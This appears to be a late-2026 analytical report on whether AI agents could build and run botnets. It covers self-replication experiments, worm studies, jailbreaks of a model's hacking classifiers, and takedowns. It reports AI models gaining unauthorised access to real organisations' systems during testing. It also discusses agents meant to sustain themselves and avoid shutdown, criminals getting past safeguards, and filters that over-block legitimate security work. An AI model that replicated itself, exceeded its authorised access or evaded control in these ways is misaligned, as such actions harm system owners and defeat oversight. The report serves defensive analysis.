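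So one model completed the whole chain, and another succeeded on cheap hardware. GLM-5.2 is well above the size that Zhou and Freeman call small, and the models that might fit on a group of television boxes can't yet complete the chain. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with working replicators possible soon after. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget he would have said the time to worry was the summer of 2027, only months later.

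Accounts of the break-in step differ. iXBT reports that the researchers left it out because earlier work had already shown that small models could break in. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the exploit in the test network was trivial. They may be describing different parts of the study, but the AI did not have to overcome real security in either account. The earlier work is also weaker evidence about small models than it sounds, because the model in Guan and colleagues' worm needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, twenty times as much as one television box has.

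#### Would the devices be worth having?

In another part of the study, each copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, left notes for later copies about what had worked. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. The model itself never changed, though iXBT describes the process as artificial evolution. The notes served the same purpose as the files that help a coding agent resume a long project. The improvement is large for a model of this size, and it cost almost nothing.

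iXBT also reports an estimate that a swarm the size of KimWolf, with over two million devices, would have only as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. That is 50,000 devices for each chip. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs for their experiments, so a worldwide botnet of this kind might think little faster than a university laboratory.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings. If each doubling took three days, a figure chosen only for illustration, the growth would take about two months, provided the copies kept finding vulnerable devices and nobody interfered. Both conditions become harder to meet as a botnet grows.

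Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that running a small model on cheap televisions isn't a security crisis. But Zhou and Freeman describe their tests as simplified and their replicator as slow. The more dramatic claims, such as a botnet taking over the entire internet within a year, come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

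Bailey's objection is more basic, because he expects a real AI botnet to put only a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Carbonato is already fairly close to this, since a model writes the commands and the agents on the infected servers carry them out. Such a botnet is much easier to build than one that carries its own model, but it depends on the machines that run the model. If someone shuts those down, the infected devices get no new instructions.

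### What the tests leave out

The four experiments on spreading made different parts of the job easy:

| Experiment | Breaking in | Installing the copy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University's study | Not tested | By the AI | 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded |
| Palisade's study | By the AI, through planted flaws | By the AI, on powerful machines | 81% of attempts, installing a different model |
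| Guan and colleagues | By the AI, through planted flaws | By the AI, with tools written for it | 61.8% of 33 machines in a week |
| Zhou and Freeman | Left out or trivial | By the AI | All eight machines in four of five runs |

The best results in each column come from different models on different hardware, so together they don't show that one worm could complete every step. A model strong enough to break in may be too large to install on the next device. Needing to complete several steps can also lower the chance of success. If a copy had a 44% chance of taking over a machine and an independent 69% chance of setting up itself and its model there, it would complete both steps about 30% of the time. It could try again, but on a real network each attempt gives someone another chance to notice.

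The largest omission from these experiments is alarms and defenders. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could pick up. A criminal's version might be stealthier, but it might also be slower, since an agent that has to avoid attention can't try everything. These experiments measured neither effect, so their success rates shouldn't be treated as an upper or lower limit for real attacks.

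These test networks were also built to be attacked, so an agent can assume that a way through exists. On the internet, it may spend hours on a machine with no usable flaw. The DeepSeek agent had this problem when it found no suitable target among 25,000 installations.

AISI's ranges don't test whether an agent can break into a network from outside, because the agent starts with access to a machine inside it. Guan and colleagues' worm also started on the network it attacked. Other evidence partly fills this gap, since the attackers who used Cairn got into ten organisations from outside.

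Agents have also gained access to outside systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that several OpenAI models accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. So agents can get into some systems that nobody set up as test targets, although these incidents don't show how often they would succeed.

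There is less evidence about what happens afterwards. Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies could retake a machine after its owner had cleaned it, but nobody cleaned any machines during their runs. The runs also lasted only seven days, while a botnet operator has to keep control of devices for months.

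## Does skill at building software make autonomous botnets likely?

Coding agents make it easier to write a botnet, but a lack of code has rarely stopped people from having one. Finding enough devices, keeping control of them and earning money from them are harder than writing the code. AI has begun to help with parts of this work, but there is no publicly known case of an AI running a large botnet.

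### Botnet code was already cheap

The Mirai botnet infected household devices in 2016, and its source code became public the same year. VPN Central's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals* links that release to a large family of variants, including Aisuru and KimWolf. Since the release, anyone building such a botnet has been able to start from a working program.

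*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 study by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes the market for Zeus, a program for stealing banking passwords. Zeus appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its code leaked, the market for copies collapsed, and customers instead paid sellers a monthly fee to configure and maintain the program. If AI made all new code nearly free, criminals would probably still pay for that kind of work.

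Many botnet customers never needed the code, because they could rent infected machines. Around 2015, renting 1,000 of them in Britain cost $120 a month, according to ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts*. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a blog post about Collier and colleagues' research, explains that such services had already reduced the skill a customer needed to almost nothing.

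The Hacker News' *TuxBot v3 Evolution Shows Signs of LLM-Assisted IoT Botnet Development* (2026) summarises Unit 42's analysis of TuxBot, a botnet that a developer built with a language model's help. It has a control server, a panel for selling attacks and code for breaking into more than 30 families of household devices. Much of it derives from three older botnets, including Mirai and Aisuru. The developer apparently started about a year before the first known sample appeared in January 2026.

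Several of TuxBot's functions didn't work, and the developer had left the model's safety disclaimer and some of its reasoning in the files. Unit 42 thinks a manual review would have caught the errors, and that better versions may exist. The AI wrote plenty of code, but the developer either didn't check it or couldn't tell that parts of it were broken. Agents from late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

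The argument's first premise, that agents can build complete software alone, is close to true for a botnet's own programs, but that doesn't change much. A control system can also be tiny. The files that bandcampro's agent used to rebuild his control system came to about five kilobytes.

### Keeping a large botnet running

Unit 42 dates Aisuru to August 2024 and says its operators moved to Android television boxes in about August 2025. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2026) say the number of new devices joining KimWolf quadrupled within a week in early October 2025, at the start of a rise to 800,000. Synthient later estimated that KimWolf had well over two million devices, many of them in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, estimates that Aisuru and KimWolf together have between one and four million devices. It measured one of their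 attacks at 31.4 terabits per second. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and KimWolf more than 25,000.

The size of Aisuru and Kimwolf brought their operators constant trouble. By mid-January 2026, the network company Lumen had blocked more than 550 of the botnets' control servers (Paganini, 2026, *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*). The operators sometimes had replacements running within hours, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. When they apparently tried to send new software to the infected devices, the traffic drew attention to the servers it came from, and those went offline too. Unit 42 found that the developers added a function to Kimwolf in response to the December 2025 takedowns.

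Running a botnet depends more on an agent's ability to work for long periods than writing the first version does, because defenders keep trying to shut the botnet down and the operator has to remember what has already failed. Bandcampro's agent did move a control server and repair the connection. But the botnet had only one server and eight computers, and nobody noticed it was down until he returned.

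Much of the remaining work is dull. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, and found that they spent most of their time on maintenance and support. The largest booters have dozens of servers. Someone has to rent, configure and secure them, and move them whenever a hosting company bans them. Few competent people want this job, and boredom is a common reason for quitting. When a competent worker quits, the service can quickly lose its reputation and customers.

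The best argument for the third premise, that the parts of a botnet other than software can also be automated, is that agents don't get bored. But criminals have been slow to use agents this way. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI on criminal forums, drawing on 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They found almost no talk of using agents to run botnets, spread infections or cash out, and no market for such services. In a further sample up to July 2026, some people were using agents for dull administrative tasks. Established operators may have done so earlier without discussing it in public.

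### Getting onto millions of devices

KimWolf grew by exploiting weaknesses in residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. This one kind of weakness gave it access to a huge number of devices. On November 2, 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, made up of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes that came with malicious software already installed. The takedown probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other devices. Preinstalling the software required no break-in, but it did require access to the supply chain, which programming skill doesn't provide.

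AI is getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system Google discovered on an attacker's exposed server. The system compares popular web applications before and after a security update to look for the flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, so someone was using the system for real attacks, although a note in its files labeled it a pilot.

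The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Household devices are a different kind of target, but a similar system might work on any product whose maker publishes updates, and many owners of household devices never install them. Google also counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. It is unclear how much of this increase is due to AI. Language models also produce attack code that fails. After one pair of software fixes in October, hundreds of supposed attacks that didn't work appeared online.

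AI is therefore lowering this obstacle for websites and servers. The argument that it will also do so for millions of household devices is based on laboratory results and the similarity between the tasks.

### Hosting, and the price of the AI itself

A botnet operator who uses agents has to pay for the model as well as the control servers. Google calls the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (September 2026).

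Attackers can avoid much of that cost through theft. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers used AI at a victim's expense. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in one day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. In another case, an attacker set up a group of agents inside an organisation's cloud account and used them to steal thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. The attack also used the victim's hosting, so its traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses.

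But stolen access to language models can disappear at any time. One botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked its credentials. A botnet that depends on stolen access must keep finding more, in addition to replacing its servers and devices.

A botnet that uses ordinary hosting still depends on suppliers. KimWolf used servers leased from a company that advertises game hosting. The company's co-founder told Krebs on Security that it dealt with the customer as soon as it received a complaint in December 2025. An agent could plausibly fill in such a company's order form, but no known criminal case shows an agent renting and paying for its own servers over months.

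### Noise and rivals

Speed partly conflicts with secrecy. Google writes that the AI attack tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects the tools to improve. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals use AI to make fake social media accounts behave more like people, but avoiding detection at scale still takes a lot of human work.

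A botnet that floods targets with traffic is conspicuous however carefully its software is written. Some of Aisuru's attacks sent more than 1.5 terabits per second from broadband providers' customers, which disrupted the providers. According to Paganini, Aisuru avoided government and military targets. But the Justice Department alleges that the infrastructure it seized from the four botnets was used to attack the Department of Defense. An operator who rents out a botnet has to control which targets its customers attack, and better code doesn't solve that problem.

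Competition from other criminals is also an obstacle. TuxBot shuts down competing programs on the devices it infects, and the server that Google found held tools for removing other attackers' access. The day after the March 2026 operation against Aisuru and KimWolf, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new challenger had already appeared.

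If AI allows more people to build botnets, attack capacity will not grow in proportion, because the botnets will compete for many of the same devices. The four botnets in the March operation had about three million devices, or 750,000 each on average. A hundred botnets sharing that number would average 30,000 each. AI could also find new flaws that expose more devices, so the total might still grow.

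### Turning control into money

A single infected device earns very little. At the 2015 price of $120 a month per thousand devices, the eight computers in bandcampro's botnet would bring in about a dollar a month, and two million devices would bring in about $240,000 if all of them were rented out. These are only order-of magnitude estimates, because the price is old and applied to machines in Britain. Bandcampro's computers were worth more for the clinic's data than for their internet connections.

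The same rental price gives a rough idea of when an AI operator pays for itself. A million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra cost $10, as much as the monthly rent for 83 devices. That is trivial for a botnet of KimWolf's size, but a few dozen machines wouldn't bring in enough rent in a month to cover it. A botnet that small would need stolen AI, a cheap model, or machines that held something valuable.

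In October 2025, Aisuru's operators began renting out devices as proxies, which Krebs on Security describes as more lucrative, more sustainable and less conspicuous than denial-of-service attacks. To make that change, they had to recognise a better market and find buyers. An agent could write the advertisements and answer customers' questions, which Collier and colleagues found took up a lot of a booter operator's time. It would be harder for an agent to win the trust of buyers who expect to be cheated.

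More supply would also push prices down. Hughes and colleagues report that in 2026 people often posted that they had finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it. Those posts were about software in general, but they show the same difficulty.

Governments can pay for servers and models from a budget, so they don't have this problem. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states have strong reasons to build autonomous systems for attacking electricity, fuel and water supplies. They think AI tools already exist for nearly every stage of an attack and the main task left is to combine them. Combining them may be the hardest part, since errors accumulate from one stage to the next, but a state could keep trying long after a criminal had run out of money.

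### What experts expected, and what has happened since

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to TechInformed. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review* summarises the report's reasons: over long sequences of steps, models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from simple errors without help.

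This finding no longer holds for individual break-ins. Attackers using Cairn got into organisations with little more than a one-line goal, and in Amazon's case the agents recovered from many hours of failure. In early September, Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines in use, but in November it reported its first case of discovery and exploitation without a person. The finding still holds for botnets, because no known case runs from recruiting devices to earning money without human help.

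*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" in 2026. That description is now out of date, but the paper's argument about who benefits from AI has held up better. Citing the security company CrowdStrike, CSIS expects attackers with moderate resources to gain most, because they know enough to check an AI's work but have lacked the staff to operate on a large scale. The most capable states could already do most of what AI offers, and beginners often can't tell when it is wrong. CSIS gives the example of one capable operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and directed every stage.

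Ready-made harnesses weaken the point about beginners, because the people who wrote them have already supplied some of the judgment that a beginner lacks. In November 2026, the FBI warned about one such harness, ARTEX, an open-source attack tool that runs on language models. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.

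Hughes and colleagues are the most sceptical. They describe two extremes for how AI could change crime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", someone can buy a whole criminal gang as an automated package. In "Vibercrime", AI helps people write code while the business stays much the same. They find hints of the Stand-Alone Complex but mostly Vibercrime. AI coding tools mainly save time for people who can already program, while beginners do better with ready-made scripts. They advise policymakers not to panic.

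Their explanation, that coding was not what limited criminal businesses, fits the history of botnets well. Their evidence for slow adoption is weaker because it comes from forums that anyone can join, which professional groups may avoid. The researchers answer that successful tools would normally have led to guides and services for sale there. Google has since described underground shops that resell stolen AI access, although these aren't services for running botnets. The data also end on July 10, 2026, before the attacks with ARTEX and Cairn that began that August, so the study is good evidence up to that summer but can't show what changed in the autumn.

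In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee, Rosen and colleagues describe future systems that could plan and carry out long attack campaigns at the level of the best criminal groups without meaningful human direction. These agents would also set up their own infrastructure, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down, which is very close to what the third premise requires. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, IAPS researchers say such an agent must at least be able to run operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least $1 million. They think such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade.

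The date may come sooner than projected, because the projection used an older estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles every eight months. AISI's later estimate is 4.7 months. An improvement that takes three years at the slower rate takes about 21 months at the faster one. However, both rates come from tests of hacking skill, which don't measure whether an agent can earn money or replace lost servers for months.

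The institute's threshold is also higher than a botnet of household devices requires. Krebs on Security reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator of KimWolf in May 2026. He and a teenager were the two prime suspects, far fewer than the tens of experienced hackers in the institute's definition. An agent might therefore be able to run a large botnet before it meets that definition.

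### Four different outcomes

"AI could run botnets" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

#### A skilled attacker works faster

The developer of VoidLink has already built a large working program in about a week, and the attacker in Mandiant's case planned and completed a mass theft of passwords in an afternoon. Agents would probably help botnet operators less with writing the first version of their malware than with responding to defenders. KimWolf's operators could already restore some servers within hours, and an agent could help them do so at any time of day and test several changes to the malware at once.

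#### An unskilled person becomes able

The evidence is mixed. Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, argues that AI has "democratized" cybercrime. It cites FunkSec, a ransomware group with limited skill and largely AI-written code that briefly became the world's most prolific in 2024. CSIS cites the same group but says AI-written criminal code often contains serious errors. Both accounts can be true, because flawed software can still do a lot of harm.

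A beginner can now probably get working botnet control software from an agent. TuxBot suggests that some will end up with broken software, and bandcampro, who ran a working botnet, had years of criminal experience. Beginners would also still need devices and customers. The most likely result is more small, badly run botnets, with few growing to KimWolf's size.

#### An agent runs a botnet on a human's goal

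Bandcampro's agent came close to this on a very small scale, though he gave it one task after another instead of a lasting goal. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) reports that the agent suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. An agent that can do this might need few instructions beyond being told to keep the botnet running.

Established operators have the most to gain because they already have devices, suppliers and buyers but lack people willing to look after servers. Existing agents seem capable of most of the routine work of running a botnet of hundreds or thousands of machines, so an autonomous botnet of that size is likely, if one hasn't already run unnoticed. An autonomous botnet of millions of machines under constant attack from defenders is plausible but untested. A person would probably still handle the money and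 step in after a major seizure.

#### An agent sustains itself with no operator

To run a botnet autonomously, an agent would have to do everything, including paying its own costs. The closest known design is the agent that Symantec captured. According to TechRadar, Symantec believes the agent's makers meant it to sustain itself, with each break-in able to fund the next. But a list of its tools and permissions doesn't show that it can cover its costs.

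An agent would find it much harder to keep a botnet running for a long time than to start one. Suppose the agent runs on stolen AI access, the rightful owner revokes that access every day, and the agent has a 99% chance each day of finding a replacement in time. It would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 days but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Spare access would improve these odds considerably, as would running its own model on machines it controls. But the calculation leaves out the agent's other needs, such as new devices and a way to spend what it earns.

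AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a July 2026 hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says that the agents in similar incidents at OpenAI did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was very lax. Agents can therefore attack someone without a malicious operator. But the testers provided and paid for the computers these agents ran on, so the incidents are little evidence of whether an agent could support itself.

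In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it's too early to tell whether he was right. A small group of agents that survives for some weeks on stolen computing power seems possible with current models. A self-supporting botnet of KimWolf's size seems unlikely by September 2027, because it would have to overcome every obstacle at once.

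## What can hinder AI-built botnets?

An AI-built botnet needs a model to build it, servers to send orders from and devices to infect, and defenders can interfere with each of these. Safeguards on commercial models slow some criminals down, but they don't affect anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Taking down servers disrupts a botnet temporarily, and AI could shorten the disruption. Protecting devices works no matter which model an attacker uses, but many household devices are never protected.

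### Refusals, filters and bans

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and decide who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

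Anthropic did this by offering one model under two names. Approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else could use Claude Fable 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to get around the classifiers. In a separate trial, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, and found none. AISI made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

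Within days of the release, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But every blocked attempt gives Anthropic another reason to review the account, so filters and monitoring work better together than alone.

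Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and instead aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 divided their attacks into harmless-looking tasks, and such records might expose a similar group sooner. The records are less useful if an attacker spreads the work over several companies' models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that attackers already do this and that no single company may then see enough to recognise the attack.

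Strict filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer blocked cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless requests. Anthropic is also widening access to the unfiltered version. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply, and each new customer adds an account that a criminal might steal.

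Evidence from actual criminals is less encouraging than Anthropic's tests. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, collected logs that criminals' AI tools had left behind. Most of these criminals got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, across models and platforms. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which complied.

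Another, who seems to have understood little about programming, had a model write software for denial-of-service attacks. He apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object, probably because so many devices were connecting, but it had already written the basic program.

The model's objections had some effect even when they came late, because he had to argue with it every time something needed fixing. A botnet needs constant upkeep, so this hinders its operator more than someone who wants a single program. Talos's sample probably also makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because people who give up after the first refusal leave few logs worth studying.

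### Models that nobody can withdraw

Filters, monitoring and bans require control over access to the model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Anyone can then run a copy privately, and skilled users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the refusals hardly slowed the tests.

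AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models and found that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The costs in the table are for a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's cyber ranges. A run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Open-weight model | Similar closed model on single hacking tasks | Result on the main cyber range | Cost of a range run |
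|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

All of these costs are far below the price of a run of this length at GPT-6 Astra's list rate for input, which would be about $1,000. This is probably because an agent resends most of its text at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed.

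DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about a seventieth as much per run as Opus, but it also achieves less. For a fairer comparison, on the single tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker could use the savings to try more often. If V4-Pro had a 2% chance of completing some attack, 71 independent attempts for the price of one Opus run would give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But more attempts would not help if it always got stuck at the same step.

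The lag matters because it gives defenders time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought large jumps in hacking skill, appeared in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between August and November. AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. It also compared the models on only a few cyber ranges. The head start may therefore be longer than seven months, but defenders can't count on that.

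Botnet operators also don't need the best model. The worm that spread through Guan and colleagues' test network ran on an open-weight model from 2025, and the attackers who broke into ten organisations with Cairn used Chinese models that didn't refuse.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many users of open-weight models rent access from a company that runs them. That company has some control because it can close a user's account, though the user can then go to a competitor.

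### Hosting firms and registrars

Investigators can seize a botnet's control servers from the hosting company and its domain from the registrar, the company that sells and manages web addresses. The infected devices then get no orders, or they contact a computer that defenders control.

In October 2026, the FBI and European police took action against Virtualine, a hosting company that openly sought criminals as customers. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that Virtualine had been selling a protection plan since March. The company promised that if the police made an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to another shell company and switch it back on.

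Dutch police seized dozens of Virtualine's machines, taking hundreds of virtual servers offline, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Within hours, the company said in a posted letter that rebranding and carrying on might take a day or less. Parts of a network linked to Virtualine stayed reachable, but few other networks still passed traffic to it.

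The security firm Silent Push counted 50 hosting companies of this kind that had lost their network identifiers in the previous 12 months. A network needs one to exchange traffic with the rest of the internet. But according to Help Net Security, a company can get a new one in two to five business days. The police may gain more from the data they took on over 3,000 customers, because they still have it even if the company changes its name and identifier.

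### What a takedown is worth

Suppose a control server runs for U hours on average before defenders block it, and the operator then needs R hours to restore service. The botnet is under its operator's control for this share of the time:

U / (U + R)

If defenders take 100 hours to find each server and the operator takes ten hours to replace it, the servers are up 91% of the time. If defenders find each server in ten hours, that share falls to 50%. If the operator then uses an agent that restores service in one hour, it returns to 91%. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so replacing servers ten times faster cancels out finding them ten times faster.

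This assumes that the infected devices can find the new server. Bandcampro's agent had a replacement running in six minutes, but nobody had seized his old server or its address. If the devices keep contacting a domain that now belongs to the police, they won't reach the new server, however quickly an agent sets it up.

Botnet developers are working on ways to survive takedowns, with or without AI. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version of KimWolf that looks up its control server in a record on a public blockchain, which no registrar can delete. This version was already active in February, a month before police seized the servers behind older versions, so it was not a response to that operation. It is unclear whether the original developers made it.

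Defenders can also disrupt botnets that have no central server. In Sality, which had been active since at least 2003, infected computers passed messages directly to one another. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that on August 31, 2026, authorities and the security company CrowdStrike used this design to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the botnet's operators. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takedown it had carried out. An adaptive worm without a central server would be a similar target, but defenders would want to disrupt it sooner than they did Sality.

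### After the March 2026 takedown

The March operation against Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets is a good test of how long the effects last, because Cloudflare counts the attacks it blocks. In two reports, on the first half of the year and on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) gives figures for attacks above one terabit per second, the size for which these botnets were known:

| Period in 2026 | Attacks above one terabit per second |
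|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its later report that the third-quarter drop may be a result of the March operation. But that does not easily explain why the number first rose sixfold in the three months right after the operation.

Another explanation is that attackers changed their methods. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger answers to the victim. One type of reflection attack grew by 580% in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third. The largest attacks rose and fell over the same period, so they may have depended more on this method than on the four botnets. This is a guess, because Cloudflare doesn't break the largest attacks down by method.

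Other figures show no lasting drop in attacks. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter, up from an average of 11.6 million per quarter in the first half of the year. Traffic from Mirai-type botnets peaked in August at 57 petabytes, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic Cloudflare blocked that quarter.

Seizing a botnet's server doesn't repair the infected devices, so rivals can take them over. FastNetMon reports that one day before the operation, researchers at Nokia described a new botnet that ran on tens of thousands of Android television boxes and deleted its rivals' software.

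Other takedowns also need repeating. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three malware services in November 2026. One of the services was StealC, which steals passwords. Police had already taken 326 servers from StealC and another service in June, and in November they found 102 more that belonged to StealC. Either its operators had rebuilt, or the first round had missed part of the network. But the police also cleaned 681 hacked websites that spread malware from one of the other services, and its operators can't replace those simply by renting more.

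Arrests may disrupt botnets for longer than seizures do. Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026) notes that Europol's announcement of the November operation mentions no arrests. Canada has extradited KimWolf's alleged operator to the United States. Police can't arrest an AI agent, but nearly every botnet that AI might run in the near future would still have a person who sets its goal and collects the money.

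### Closing the way in

Once an owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, with or without AI. Makers can provide the same protection by shipping devices that are secure by default, meaning that the owner doesn't have to do anything to make them safe. The new botnet that FastNetMon describes got into television boxes through a maintenance interface that was open to the internet. The makers could have switched that interface off before selling the boxes.

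A home router may not protect the devices behind it, though many owners assume it does. The U.S. Justice Department says that KimWolf and JackSkid infected devices that a router would traditionally shield, so each device needs its own protection, such as a unique password and automatic updates. These measures work only if the device's maker is honest and competent. They don't help with boxes sold with malicious software already installed, or with the millions of insecure devices that people bought years ago and still use.

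### Watching what a program does

Much security software recognises malware by its signature, a fixed feature such as a fingerprint of the file or a typical piece of code. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, this works against ordinary botnets because every infected device follows the same plan, so one signature or one patch can stop them all. An agent that writes new code for each target removes this shared weakness.

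Defenders can instead look for suspicious behaviour. A camera that suddenly contacts thousands of addresses is suspicious whatever code it runs. Agents vary their attacks, but their behaviour still has recognisable patterns. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment sent hundreds of requests to a language model for each machine it attacked, and a company could look for that traffic.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that even modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chances. The risk of detection compounds over the steps of an attack, just as errors do. If each of an attack's 32 steps has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the attacker has a 72% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 5% per step, that chance falls to 19%.

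An alarm is useful only if someone responds. A company with security staff can disconnect a machine, but nobody watches the alarms of a television box. Malicious agents may also blend in, because more and more companies run legitimate agents on their networks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose several layers of detection. One is a verifiable identity for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, so those would stand out. Another is decoys designed for AI attackers. Symantec has already captured an agent's complete instructions with a decoy.

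For household devices, detection has to happen elsewhere in the network. Cloudflare gives hosting and internet providers a free list of IP addresses used in attacks, and over 800 networks have signed up for it. Providers can use the list to find customers with infected devices, though Cloudflare doesn't report how many devices providers have cleaned or cut off.

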